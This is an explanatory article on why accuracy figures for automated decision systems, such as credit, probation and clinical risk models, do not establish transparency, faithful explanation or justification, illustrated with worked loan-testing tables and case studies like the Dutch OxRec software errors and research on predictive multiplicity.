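# Whether accuracy testing can establish the transparency and explainability of automated decision systems

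## Accuracy, transparency and explanation as three separate claims

An automated decision system is software whose output makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person. Banks use such systems to grant and refuse loans, employers to screen job applicants, and public agencies to decide who receives benefits. The people affected often want to know how these decisions are made, as do the officials who supervise the organisations. Many organisations respond with test results showing that their software is usually right. A demand for openness can mean several different things, each requiring its own evidence, so whether test results are a good response depends on what people asked for.

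A hypothetical lender refuses a woman a loan. When she asks why, the lender replies that its system is 84% accurate.

The figure comes from an accuracy test, which compares a system's outputs with known correct answers on cases that were not used to build it. The lender ran its software on the records of 10,000 past loans for which it already knew who had repaid, and the output matched the outcome for 8,400 of them. That result would matter to an investor in the lender, but it describes 10,000 other people and is not based on anything in her application. The lender could send the same sentence to everyone it approved that day, so the sentence cannot be the reason for her refusal. Nor can she conclude that her refusal has an 84% chance of being right, since a system may be right far more often about approvals than about refusals, or the other way round.

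In the United States, a lender that explained a credit denial only by citing its system's accuracy would not meet its legal obligations. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), a set of policy case studies, describes the rule. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which fills in its details, a creditor that denies credit must state the specific, principal reasons and cannot just describe its general policies. The regulation's sample reasons include "limited credit experience." Lawmakers wanted applicants to be able to correct errors or improve their credit, and they expected creditors who must give reasons to be less inclined to discriminate. An accuracy figure serves neither aim. The case studies also record a complaint that the notices consumers receive are rarely easy to read or act on, so a lender can comply with the rule and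 still leave an applicant with little understanding of the denial.

### How a model learns to decide

Some automated decision systems run on rules that officials wrote by hand, but most of the argument about openness concerns systems that learn their rules from data. In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) borrow a standard definition of machine learning, in which a program improves at a task, according to a measure of performance, through experience. For the lender, the task is to predict whether a borrower will repay. The experience is an archive of old loans, separate from the 10,000 it kept back for the test. The measure of performance is some count of the errors.

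Each old loan in the archive has features and a label. The features are the information about the borrower that the system uses, such as income, existing debts and years in the current job. The label is the recorded outcome that the system learns to predict, in this case whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. Training typically starts with a rough formula. The training software applies the formula to the features of the old loans, compares the predictions with the labels, adjusts the formula to reduce the error, and repeats this until further adjustment brings little gain. The finished formula is the model. It takes a new applicant's features and returns a number for how likely the applicant is to default.

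To turn that number into a decision, someone at the lender has to choose a threshold, and the software then refuses everyone whose predicted risk is above it. At some lenders a loan officer signs off on each case, but if the officer nearly always follows the score, the system still largely determines the result.

This procedure does not check whether a feature is a good reason for refusing somebody a loan. If people who applied at two in the morning defaulted more often in the archive, the formula can use the hour of application just as it uses income. Training fits the formula to the labels, and an accuracy test measures that fit on new cases, both regardless of how the match comes about.

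### The five terms and the evidence for each

Accuracy, transparency and explanation are the claims that organisations most often make, or confuse with one another. Two other terms help prevent misleading claims about explanation: justification, which is an account of why a decision is right, and faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the system did.

| Term | Question | Who tends to ask it | Evidence that would settle it |
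|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often does the output match the correct answer? | The lender's managers, bank supervisors | A test on cases kept out of training |
| Transparency | What is this system for, what went into it, how well does it perform and who runs it? | Regulators, journalists, applicants who may not know that software was involved | Disclosed documents that an outsider can check |
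| Explanation | Why did the system give this output? | The refused applicant, a developer looking for a fault | An account of which features led to the output, and how |
| Faithfulness | Is that account true of the system? | Auditors, courts, the applicant's lawyer | Experiments on the system itself, such as changing a feature that the explanation names and watching the output |
| Justification | Why is this the right decision? | The applicant who disputes it, the public, a court | Facts about the case, together with a defensible standard for deciding it |

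Accuracy has the clearest definition of the three. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes its definition from an international standard, which describes accuracy as the closeness of results to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". For the lender, the accepted values are its records of who defaulted, and its test can only be as good as those records. NIST also calls for test cases that resemble the conditions of real use, and for documentation of the test method alongside the accuracy figure. The standards use "validation" to mean objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of its intended use, which is broader than the accuracy test practitioners often call by that name. If one of those requirements is to give refused applicants the true reasons for their refusal,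 measuring accuracy does not complete the lender's validation.

Transparency is the disclosure of facts about a system, and the lender's reply does disclose some. Loi and colleagues divide the disclosure they want into value transparency (what goal the system pursues, and for whom that goal is valuable), translation transparency (how the designers turned the goal into something measurable) and performance transparency (how well the system does, and on what tests and data). The 84% figure belongs under performance, and the applicant cannot learn the rest from it alone. For example, she cannot tell whether the system aims to limit defaults or to pick out the most profitable customers, because it could be 84% accurate at either.

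An explanation is an account of why the system gave the output it gave, in one case or in general. Developers have many methods for producing one, and the result is typically a short list of the features that counted most against the applicant. This list often comes from a second, simpler program that approximates the model, so it may be wrong. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* cites research in which explanations were inaccurate or changed under small disturbances. When two methods disagree, data scientists have no reliable way to choose between them. Whether an explanation matches what the model did therefore needs its own name, faithfulness. Regulation B already requires that a creditor's reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so a plausible reason that played no part in the score does not qualify.

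### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Suppose the lender instead tells the applicant, truthfully, that three changes of address in two years raised her predicted risk above the threshold. She now has a faithful explanation, but she may still think it absurd to be refused a loan for moving house. To answer that objection, the lender would have to defend claims that are not about what happened inside the software: that frequent movers are more likely to default, that it is legitimate to hold their moves against them, and perhaps that it had no better measure available.

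Loi and colleagues make this objection to explanations that cite a few features as the grounds for a decision about one person. Such explanations leave out why the lender judges people by those features. The applicant has to assume the criteria are appropriate, as if she only wanted a different result next time.

Their own proposal is to justify the system as a whole. They argue that the properties that matter most morally show up only over many decisions: the model's accuracy, its benefits, and how its errors are distributed across groups. In their view, if a model serves a justifiable goal to a justifiable degree, and the organisation applies it consistently, every resulting decision is justified, including those based on mistaken predictions. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of procedural justice, in which a fair procedure can make its outcomes fair.

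If this argument is right, evidence of accuracy helps to justify the lender's procedure, but the procedure's goal and the spread of its errors need defending too. The argument is also made from the standpoint of society, or of a regulator acting for it, rather than that of the applicant. She may accept that the procedure is fair overall and still want to know whether it made a mistake in her case.

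### Cases in which the properties come apart

A model can be accurate but opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how it works because it is secret, too complex or both. The lender's model might combine several hundred features through thousands of branching rules. Its developers could print out every rule and still be unable to tell the applicant, in terms that either of them could follow, why she fell on the wrong side of the threshold. The 84% accuracy figure would still hold, because the lender needs only the model's outputs and the actual outcomes to run the test.

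A system can be easy to explain and still predict repayment poorly. If the lender replaced the model with a single rule, approving anyone who has held an account there for five years and refusing everyone else, a clerk could give a perfectly faithful explanation of any decision in one sentence. But under this rule the lender would refuse many people who would have repaid, and lend to long-standing customers who are deep in debt.

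A correct decision can also rest on a bad reason. Suppose one of the 10,000 past loans went to a borrower who defaulted because the repayments came to more than he had left each month after rent. The system flagged him as a likely defaulter, so the test counts him among the 8,400 successes. But it flagged him because a clerk had attached a stranger's default to his file. If the lender had refused him, it could have given the excellent justification that he could not afford the loan. That justification would have been true, but it would have been an unfaithful explanation of the system's decision because it had nothing to do with the output. The error would also have stayed in his file, where it could count against him once he could afford to borrow, and whatever let the clerk make it could lead to the same mistake in the file of an applicant who would have repaid.

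### How NIST separates the characteristics

The US framework that NIST published in 2023 separates accuracy, transparency and explainability. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. Accuracy comes under validity. NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and the base for the other characteristics. This makes accuracy testing especially important, but it cannot replace assessment of the others. The framework describes systems that are "accurate but opaque and uninterpretable" as undesirable, along with systems that are transparent but inaccurate.

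According to NIST, transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the output means to the user. Explanation, as used above, covers both "how" and "why". Justification is not among NIST's seven characteristics, so a lender could meet all seven and still have to show the applicant that house moves are a fair reason for refusal.

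NIST also remarks that it is hard to determine whether an opaque system is accurate. The difficulty depends on what information the tester has. A lender can test a model without looking inside it because the lender has both the outputs and the outcomes. An outsider who has only the published figure cannot tell how the lender chose the test cases or counted the errors, and needs some transparency before they can rely much on the accuracy claim.

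NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the framework as voluntary, whereas US lenders must comply with Regulation B. The seven characteristics above come from version 1.0, which is due to be replaced. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

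Bank supervision makes a similar distinction. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, has a framework for its examiners that lists sixteen components of a bank's control over these systems, with testing separate from reporting and transparency (OCC, 2026). Testing provides evidence that controls keep working, while reporting and transparency concern who monitors a system and who answers for it. None of the sixteen components has explanation in its title. The framework applies mainly to generative systems and to agents that act on their own. OCC covers conventional scoring models like the lender's in a separate bulletin on model risk.

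NIST accepts that an organisation may have to give up some predictive accuracy to get an interpretable model, and it says the choice depends on the values at stake in each setting. Some people hold that once a system has proved accurate enough on the right cases, its decisions need no explanation. Others hold that a person who loses a loan, a job or a benefit is entitled to reasons she can check and dispute, however accurate the system has been.

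## Testing how accurate a system is

The lender's 84% figure comes from a simple count, but its value as evidence depends on choices the lender made before counting. Testing follows a fixed order: the tester defines the decision and the label, sets aside unseen cases, chooses a threshold, counts the outcomes, computes the measures with their uncertainty, and compares them with a baseline. The tester then repeats the test once the system is in use.

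### Setting up the test

When a system decides whether to refuse a loan, the label is whether the borrower defaults. The lender has to define default, for example as one missed payment or as three months of arrears, and the same model's measured accuracy will differ under each definition. The lender also has to decide how long to wait before labelling a loan, since a loan granted last month has had little time to default.

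Next the lender sets aside loans for testing, because a model can pick up accidental quirks of its training data and so look more accurate on those loans than it would on new ones. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes internal validation, which uses cases from the same population as the training data, from external validation, which uses people from another place, time or setting. External validation is a harder and more useful test, because next year's applicants will not be a random sample of past applicants. A lender can approximate it by training the model on older loans and testing it on the most recent loans with known outcomes.

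The threshold comes third, and Van Calster and colleagues say it should depend on the consequences of each kind of mistake rather than be chosen to optimise a statistic. Their running example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for every one that a patient needed.

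Suppose a lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns from a borrower who repays. Among borrowers with a predicted risk of 20%, one in five should default, and the loss on that one cancels the earnings on the other four. The lender therefore refuses everyone above 20%. It should set this threshold before it sees any test results, because tuning the threshold on the test cases is a form of training on them.

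### Counting the outcomes

Of the 10,000 past loans, 2,000 ended in default. The lender runs its model, here called model A, on all 10,000 loans and finds that it would have refused 2,400 of the borrowers. Each loan falls into one of four cells.

| | Borrower defaulted | Borrower repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A refuses | 1,400 | 1,000 | 2,400 |
| Model A approves | 600 | 7,000 | 7,600 |
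| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Every common measure is a ratio of numbers in this table.

| Measure | Other names | Calculation | Result | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | | (1,400 + 7,000) / 10,000 | 84% | ±0.7 points |
| Share of defaulters caught | sensitivity, recall | 1,400 / 2,000 | 70% | ±2.0 points |
| Share of refusals that were right | precision, positive predictive value | 1,400 / 2,400 | 58% | ±2.0 points |
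| False refusal rate | false positive rate | 1,000 / 8,000 | 12.5% | ±0.7 points |

The woman the lender refused has more reason to care about the 58% than the 84%. Of the past borrowers model A would have refused, 42% repaid. The false refusal rate for the same 1,000 people is only 12.5%, because it divides the number of refused borrowers who repaid by everyone who repaid, not by everyone refused. A lender that wants to look careful can truthfully publish the 12.5% and leave out the 42%.

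The margins reflect chance in the selection of test cases. For a share p measured on n cases, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 84% on 10,000 loans, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 / 10,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. On 100 loans it would be about 7 points. ADNEX's accuracy was 79% on 894 women, and Van Calster and colleagues put the range at 77% to 82%. If a lender chooses the wrong sort of cases, testing ten times as many narrows the margin but may leave the estimate just as wrong.

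The accuracy figure also needs a baseline. If the lender approved everyone, it would be right about the 8,000 who repaid, for an accuracy of 80%. Model A improves on that by only four points. When defaults are rarer, the baseline is higher. If 2% of borrowers default, approving everyone is 98% accurate but identifies none of the defaulters.

Accuracy, though, gives equal weight to two kinds of mistake that matter differently to the lender. Suppose a repaid loan earns one unit and a default loses four. Approving everyone earns 8,000 units and loses 4 × 2,000, which leaves nothing. With model A, the lender earns 7,000 and loses 4 × 600, which leaves 4,600. The four-point gain in accuracy badly understates the model's value to the lender. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of this kind, which they call net benefit, alongside the statistical measures. Net benefit weighs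 errors by their consequences for the decision-maker, so a lender's version omits the harm of a wrongful refusal to the applicant unless someone adds it.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 15% of the borrowers it rates at 15% go on to default. To check this, the lender groups the test loans by predicted risk and compares each group's average prediction with the share that defaulted.

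| Predicted risk | Loans | Average prediction | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 5,600 | 4% | 224 | 280 | 5% |
| 10–20% | 2,000 | 15% | 300 | 320 | 16% |
| 20–50% | 1,000 | 37% | 370 | 350 | 35% |
| Over 50% | 1,400 | 79% | 1,106 | 1,050 | 75% |

The predictions add up to exactly 2,000 defaults, so a lender that checked only the total would find nothing wrong. Comparing predicted with actual defaults in each group shows that model A is overconfident, with predictions slightly too low for safe borrowers and slightly too high for risky ones. Van Calster and colleagues advise plotting these comparisons with confidence intervals, because a single summary number does not show the direction of the error.

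Many test reports instead give the "area under the curve", or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on how the scores rank borrowers. If the lender divided every predicted risk by 100, the AUC would not change, but everyone would fall below the threshold and get a loan. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, yet 23% more of the women had malignant tumours than it predicted.

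The calibration table also shows a weakness of accuracy as a target. If the lender moved its threshold from 20% to 50%, it would refuse only the 1,400 borrowers in the last row. Its accuracy would rise from 84% to 87%, because most of the people in the 20–50% group repaid, but its earnings would fall from 4,600 units to 3,850. According to Van Calster and colleagues, a model with the correct probabilities is guaranteed the best expected accuracy only when the threshold is 50%. At other thresholds, a worse model can have higher expected accuracy. When they corrected ADNEX's underestimates, its probabilities improved and it detected more cancers, but its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell.

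### Missing labels and substitute labels

The lender has to keep testing model A once it is in use. In the original test, 600 of the 7,600 approved borrowers defaulted, or 7.9%. If the rate among new borrowers climbs well above that, something has changed. But the lender will never learn whether the people it refuses would have repaid, because they never get a loan. It can therefore no longer measure the false refusal rate, which is the error rate that matters most to the people it refuses.

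The original test has the same gap, because all 10,000 loans went to people whom an earlier policy had approved, and model A will also score people whom that policy would have turned away. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it in bail decisions as well as lending. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved if released.

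Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, could measure the error from testing a model only on previously accepted borrowers, because the online lender Monedo had approved a sample of loans at random. In their simulations, this usual test suggested that about 1.4% of the people a model approved would default, while the figure on a representative sample was about 21%. The errors on Monedo's real loans were smaller but still large enough to mislead a buyer. The test result differed from the true AUC by about 0.12, on a scale that runs from 0.5 for a useless model to 1 for a perfect one.

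To correct for this, they fill in the missing outcomes many times, using a prior estimate of each rejected applicant's risk, and average the results. This cut the AUC error to about 0.01. They used the random sample to confirm that the correction had worked, but few lenders have such a sample.

Without repayment outcomes for a sample of rejected applicants, a lender can correct for the missing data only by making an assumption that its own records cannot confirm. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines a German bank that received 9,780 credit applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. If every rejected applicant would have repaid, the default rate among all applicants was 1.7%. If every one would have defaulted, it was 61%. Neither extreme is believable, but the repayment records cannot rule out either one. The paper also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates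 (2026), who found that repeatedly filling in the missing outcomes and retraining the model can raise accuracy while the share of defaulters it catches falls sharply.

More data of the same kind does not help. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) gives a minimal case in which a quarter of the outcomes are known, split evenly between yes and no. One predictor always answers no and the other always answers yes, so each is right in half of the known cases. If all the hidden outcomes are no, the first predictor is right for 87.5% of the population and the second for 12.5%. If they are all yes, these figures are reversed, but the available records are the same in both situations.

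Finding out some of the hidden outcomes helps. In an experiment on loans whose repayment was known but masked, Mansouri revealed about 16% of the hidden outcomes. Selecting the outcomes that would remove the most uncertainty eliminated a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty about the largest errors, compared with 16% for random selection. A lender cannot look up whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so it would have to grant some loans it would normally refuse and accept the extra defaults.

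Even a complete set of labels can record the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care, as a substitute for how ill the patient was. It predicted cost well, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from about 18% to 47%. Testing the algorithm against the cost labels would not have revealed the disparity, because those labels understated how ill Black patients were.

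Substitute labels are still common, and some researchers acknowledge using them. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses bank account ownership as its label because suitable default records were not available for the African applicants it studies. The paper warns that its results concern who passes a lender's first eligibility check and should not be treated as a measure of default risk. Someone who copies the accuracy figure into a sales presentation can easily leave that warning out.

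### Leaks between training and test

A test can't show how accurate a system is if the answers have leaked into the training data. The simplest leak is a duplicate, such as two nearly identical loans to the same borrower, one in the training data and one in the test data. A subtler leak is a feature that exists only because of the outcome. If the lender's records include the number of reminder letters it sent, a model can "predict" default from letters sent after the borrower stopped paying. It will do very well on old loans, but a new applicant has no such letters to count.

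A leak can also come from the way people assemble the labels. *Scaling Author Identity Disambiguation to the World of Code* (2026) describes a model that decides whether two software accounts belong to the same person. The model reached an AUC of 0.999 on the test set but only 0.56 on pairs that people had checked by hand. The labelling method had picked out pairs that all contained the same piece of text from an email address, and the model had learned to look for similar text. Holding out the test cases did not expose this fault because they were labelled by the same method as the training cases. The hand-checked pairs exposed it because their labels came from a different source.

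### A validated tool with the wrong formulas

In February 2026 the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, an investigation of the algorithms that the country's probation services use when advising judges and prosecutors. The most important one, OxRec, uses thirteen characteristics to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend within two years. Probation staff use it about 44,000 times a year, according to the Inspectorate's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026).

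OxRec had passed a validation before the services adopted it. Its developers built it on records of Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, then tested it on Dutch data. The AUC fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68 in the Netherlands, and the predicted risks were too high, so the developers lowered them. The tool's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, Overheid.nl, correctly mentions this validation.

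The software staff used did not run the formulas the developers had validated. Whoever programmed it had swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for everyone else, and had entered the weight for drug problems as 0.512 instead of 0.571. Both mistakes dated from the tool's introduction in 2018. The inspectors found them in 2025 by reading the code and its version history.

Dutch staff also defined eleven of the thirteen characteristics on the form differently from the Swedish data. In the Swedish data, for example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch staff also counted volunteering and caring for children. Staff had no way to record a severe mental illness, so the tool treated everyone as not having one.

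The inspectorate simulated possible combinations of answers with and without the faults. For general reoffending, about 21% of cases were put in the wrong risk category, and two thirds of those were rated too low. For violent reoffending, about 6% were put in the wrong category.

Seena Fazel, one of the developers, disputed how serious the errors were in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). Fazel said that the errors arose in the local software, without the original developers' involvement, and that a simulation of 100,000 people showed an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%. Even with an average that small, many people could be placed in the wrong risk category if overestimates and underestimates cancel out or if people's scores are close to a category boundary. The two simulations may also have given different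 weight to rare combinations of answers, and neither measures how often real advice was wrong.

Someone could have caught the swapped formulas without advanced statistics by working out a few cases by hand and comparing the answers with the software's. The inspectorate now recommends checking the software after every change, and the probation services have said they will stop using OxRec for the time being.

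### What a sound test report contains

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) for US banks, replacing the 2011 document that most published advice still cites. The law firm Orrick notes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the regulators also withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. A validation report that follows either older document relies on guidance no longer in force.

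The new guidance divides validation into three parts. Conceptual soundness concerns the design, assumptions and choice of data. Outcomes analysis, which includes accuracy testing, compares outputs with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks for deterioration as customers, products and markets change. The regulators also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made.

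None of this guidance is binding, and the regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI. An international specification, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), covers the measurements themselves. Its publishers marked it for revision in October 2025.

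Taken together with the failures above, these documents suggest what a report on model A should include:

- the decision, the exact definition of default, the waiting period, and any reason to doubt that the label measures what matters
- the source and dates of the test loans, how the lender kept them out of training, and how many applicants have no outcome because an earlier policy refused them
- the threshold, the costs behind it, and who chose it
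- all four cells of the outcome table, with margins of error and separate results for the groups that matter
- a calibration plot, with the AUC if the lender wants to show how well the model ranks people
- the results of approving everyone and of whatever method the model replaces
- the software version tested, and proof that the version in use gives the same outputs
- who ran the test, what uses it did not cover, and what change in the default rate would trigger a new one

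If the lender bought model A from a vendor, it may never see the code or the training data. The regulators still expect a bank in that position to understand the product's design and monitor its results. The lender can count the four outcomes itself, using only the model's outputs and its own repayment records.

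## What a passed accuracy test leaves unknown

Even if the lender's report on model A contains everything on that list and an independent expert has confirmed it, the lender still does not know which facts about an applicant lead to a refusal. More accuracy testing would not help, because the accuracy calculation does not depend on which facts those are.

### Why a score cannot identify the reasons

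Accuracy is the share of test loans for which f(x) = y, where x is the borrower's features, f(x) is the model's decision and y is the outcome. The features affect this calculation only through f(x). A list of the 10,000 borrowers' names with model A's decision beside each one would therefore also be 84% accurate, even though it contains no lending criteria.

Two models can also get the same score while making different decisions. A model matches model A's four counts if it refuses any 1,400 of the 2,000 defaulters and any 1,000 of the 8,000 repayers. The number of ways to choose those applicants has more than 1,800 digits. Nearly all of these choices would make no sense as lending rules, but some sensible rules will produce the same counts or very similar ones.

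If two models reach their decisions for different reasons but get the same score, the score is not evidence for one set of reasons over the other. Another measure or a larger test set would not solve this problem, because every measure in the lender's report compares outputs with outcomes.

Model A's score shows that it uses information correlated with repayment, since refusing 2,400 of these borrowers at random would give the right decision about 66% of the time on average. But many kinds of information correlate with repayment, including some that a lender would not want to defend in public.

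### A second model with the same four counts

The lender's developers now train model B on the same archive. Its four counts are identical to model A's. Model A relies mostly on the applicant's postcode and gaps in employment, and model B on income and existing debt. The lender runs both on the 10,000 test loans and compares their decisions.

| | Borrower defaulted | Borrower repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
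| Both models refuse | 1,150 | 650 | 1,800 |
| Only model A refuses | 250 | 350 | 600 |
| Only model B refuses | 250 | 350 | 600 |
| Both models approve | 350 | 6,650 | 7,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

For 1,200 people, or 12%, the decision depends on which model the lender chooses. Model B would have approved a quarter of the people model A refuses, including 350 of the 1,000 who would have repaid.

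The accuracy figure limits how large this disagreement can be. Each model makes 1,600 mistakes, and they share 1,000 of them: the 350 defaulters both approve and the 650 repayers both refuse. They would disagree about 3,200 people, or 32%, if they shared no mistakes, and about nobody if they shared them all. Two equally accurate models can therefore disagree on anywhere from 0% of cases to twice their error rate. At 99% accuracy the maximum is only 2%, which is a point in favour of very accurate systems. But two models that agree on every case could still reach their decisions for different reasons.

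The lender would have earned more by refusing all 1,200 people, because 42% of them defaulted, well above the 20% at which its costs justify refusal. Refusing everyone whom either model refuses would earn 5,250 units, compared with 4,600 from either model alone. Approving everyone whom either model approves would earn 3,950, even though that policy is the more accurate of the two, at 85% against 83%. The disagreement shows only that the choice between models determined which of these people got a loan, and the test results gave the lender no reason to choose one model over the other.

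### How often equally good models disagree

When models with similar accuracy give the same person different decisions, researchers call it predictive multiplicity. They call a group of such similarly accurate models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. The set usually includes every model of a given type whose accuracy is within some tolerance of the best. If the best model is 84% accurate and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set includes every model of that type that is at least 83% accurate.

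These sets arise from ordinary development work. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish three kinds of development choice. Developers make some choices for a reason, such as the type of model, some by convention, such as the size of each training step, and some arbitrarily, such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. Changing any of these choices can produce a different model that passes the same test. Freiesleben, Meding and König argue that conflicting predictions from such models can give a person grounds to contest a decision.

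The arbitrary choices alone can matter a good deal. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 medical image models for each of twenty combinations of dataset and model design. The models in each set differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. A statistical test of accuracy could distinguish only two of the 1,000 models from the best in their set. Yet the share of cases on which at least two of the 50 models disagreed ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cell images, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds. When a larger model improved accuracy, disagreement fell. On breast ultrasounds, accuracy rose from about 85% to 89%, and the share of unanimous cases rose by about 13 percentage points.

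The highest of the recent figures is based on data from COMPAS, a US tool for predicting criminal reoffending. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) used an algorithm that can list every sufficiently good decision tree, a model made of branching yes-or-no questions. The algorithm found over 2 million trees, and about 52% of people received conflicting predictions from them. That figure needs some care because a person counted as conflicted if even one tree out of 2 million gave a different prediction. The tolerance was five points on a score that combined accuracy with a penalty for complicated trees, so some of the trees were noticeably worse than the best.

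Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore also propose a conflict ratio for each person, the share of models on the minority side. It runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. A lender can use it to distinguish an applicant whom nearly every model would refuse from one on whom the models split almost evenly.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found much less disagreement among alternatives to RisCanvi, a tool that has supported decisions about inmates in Catalonia since 2009. Singh and Castillo built 78 alternative models with similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed on a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the threshold.

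So the models in the same pool disagree on 9% of people when compared in pairs, but on 30% when all of them must agree. Interpreting a published disagreement rate therefore requires knowing which measure it uses, how many models it compares and how wide the tolerance is. The lender's 12% comes from only two models, and adding a third could raise that rate but not lower it.

Singh and Castillo suggest that their rate was low partly because they had restricted the pool of models. Every model had to treat rehabilitation as lowering risk, and all had similar gaps in error rates between groups. Their result is a good reason not to assume that equal accuracy always makes decisions arbitrary. The developer has to measure how arbitrary the decisions are in a given system, since the accuracy score gives only the maximum.

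Measuring how often similarly accurate models disagree about a person need not take much computation. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend retraining the model at most a few hundred times, keeping the versions that perform about as well as the best, and comparing their predictions for each person. The retraining should use resampled data as well as new settings, because in a simulation where the truly ambiguous cases were known, models trained on identical data agreed far too often. Even with resampling, a search that finds no conflict may have missed the models that would disagree.

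### The same decision for different reasons

Models A and B agree on 1,800 refusals, but they may refuse the same person for different reasons. Suppose one of the 1,800 is a man with heavy debts who lives in a postcode where many borrowers default. Model A refuses him mainly because of where he lives, and model B mainly because of what he owes. If the lender replaced model A with model B, it would still refuse him, but the true reasons would change, and so would the notice that US law requires the lender to send him. Paying off his debts might get him a loan under model B but make little difference under model A.

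Two similarly accurate models can give the same answer for the same input while relying on different features. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, 2026) call this decision-basis multiplicity and treat it separately from predictive multiplicity, in which the models' answers differ. They trained neural networks in pools of 100, changing only one source of randomness at a time, such as the starting weights or the order of the training data. They then took pairs of similarly accurate networks that gave the same answer for the same input, and used four explanation methods to find which features each network had relied on most. These features often did not fully overlap. On the three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap most.

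Low overlap suggests that two networks work differently, but Apicella and colleagues say it does not prove this, and an explanation method can be wrong about the network it describes. The Catalan models avoid this problem because they are simple scoring sheets. Each adds up whole-number points for a list of features, so anyone can read the weights directly. Singh and Castillo found that the weights varied widely across the 78 models, even though the models mostly agreed in their assessments of people.

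*CASHomon Sets* (2026) measures how much a model depends on a feature by shuffling that feature's values among the people in the data and recording how much worse the model performs. In one set of good models, most depended on prior offences either hardly at all or almost as much as the scale allowed. In a second set, which mixed several types of model, most fell in between. A developer's choice of model type can therefore change how much a person's record counts, with little change in accuracy.

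### Right answers from shortcuts

Sometimes an accurate model's reasons are dangerous. The best-known example comes from pneumonia research that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. The most accurate model for predicting which patients would die was a neural network, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than patients in general. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthma patients in the hospital records had done well because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home might have sent away patients who needed that care to survive. Caruana and colleagues preferred less accurate models in which they could see the weight on asthma and adjust it.

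A serious reply to this example is that the network's predictions were correct for patients who received the usual treatment, since those with asthma were less likely to die. The network would also be useful for finding patients who remain at high risk under standard care. On this view, the error is using it to predict who would be at risk without treatment, and the remedy is to test a system for the exact decision it will support and forbid other uses. Reading the model's weights may do harm if doctors mistake the association between asthma and lower mortality for a causal one.

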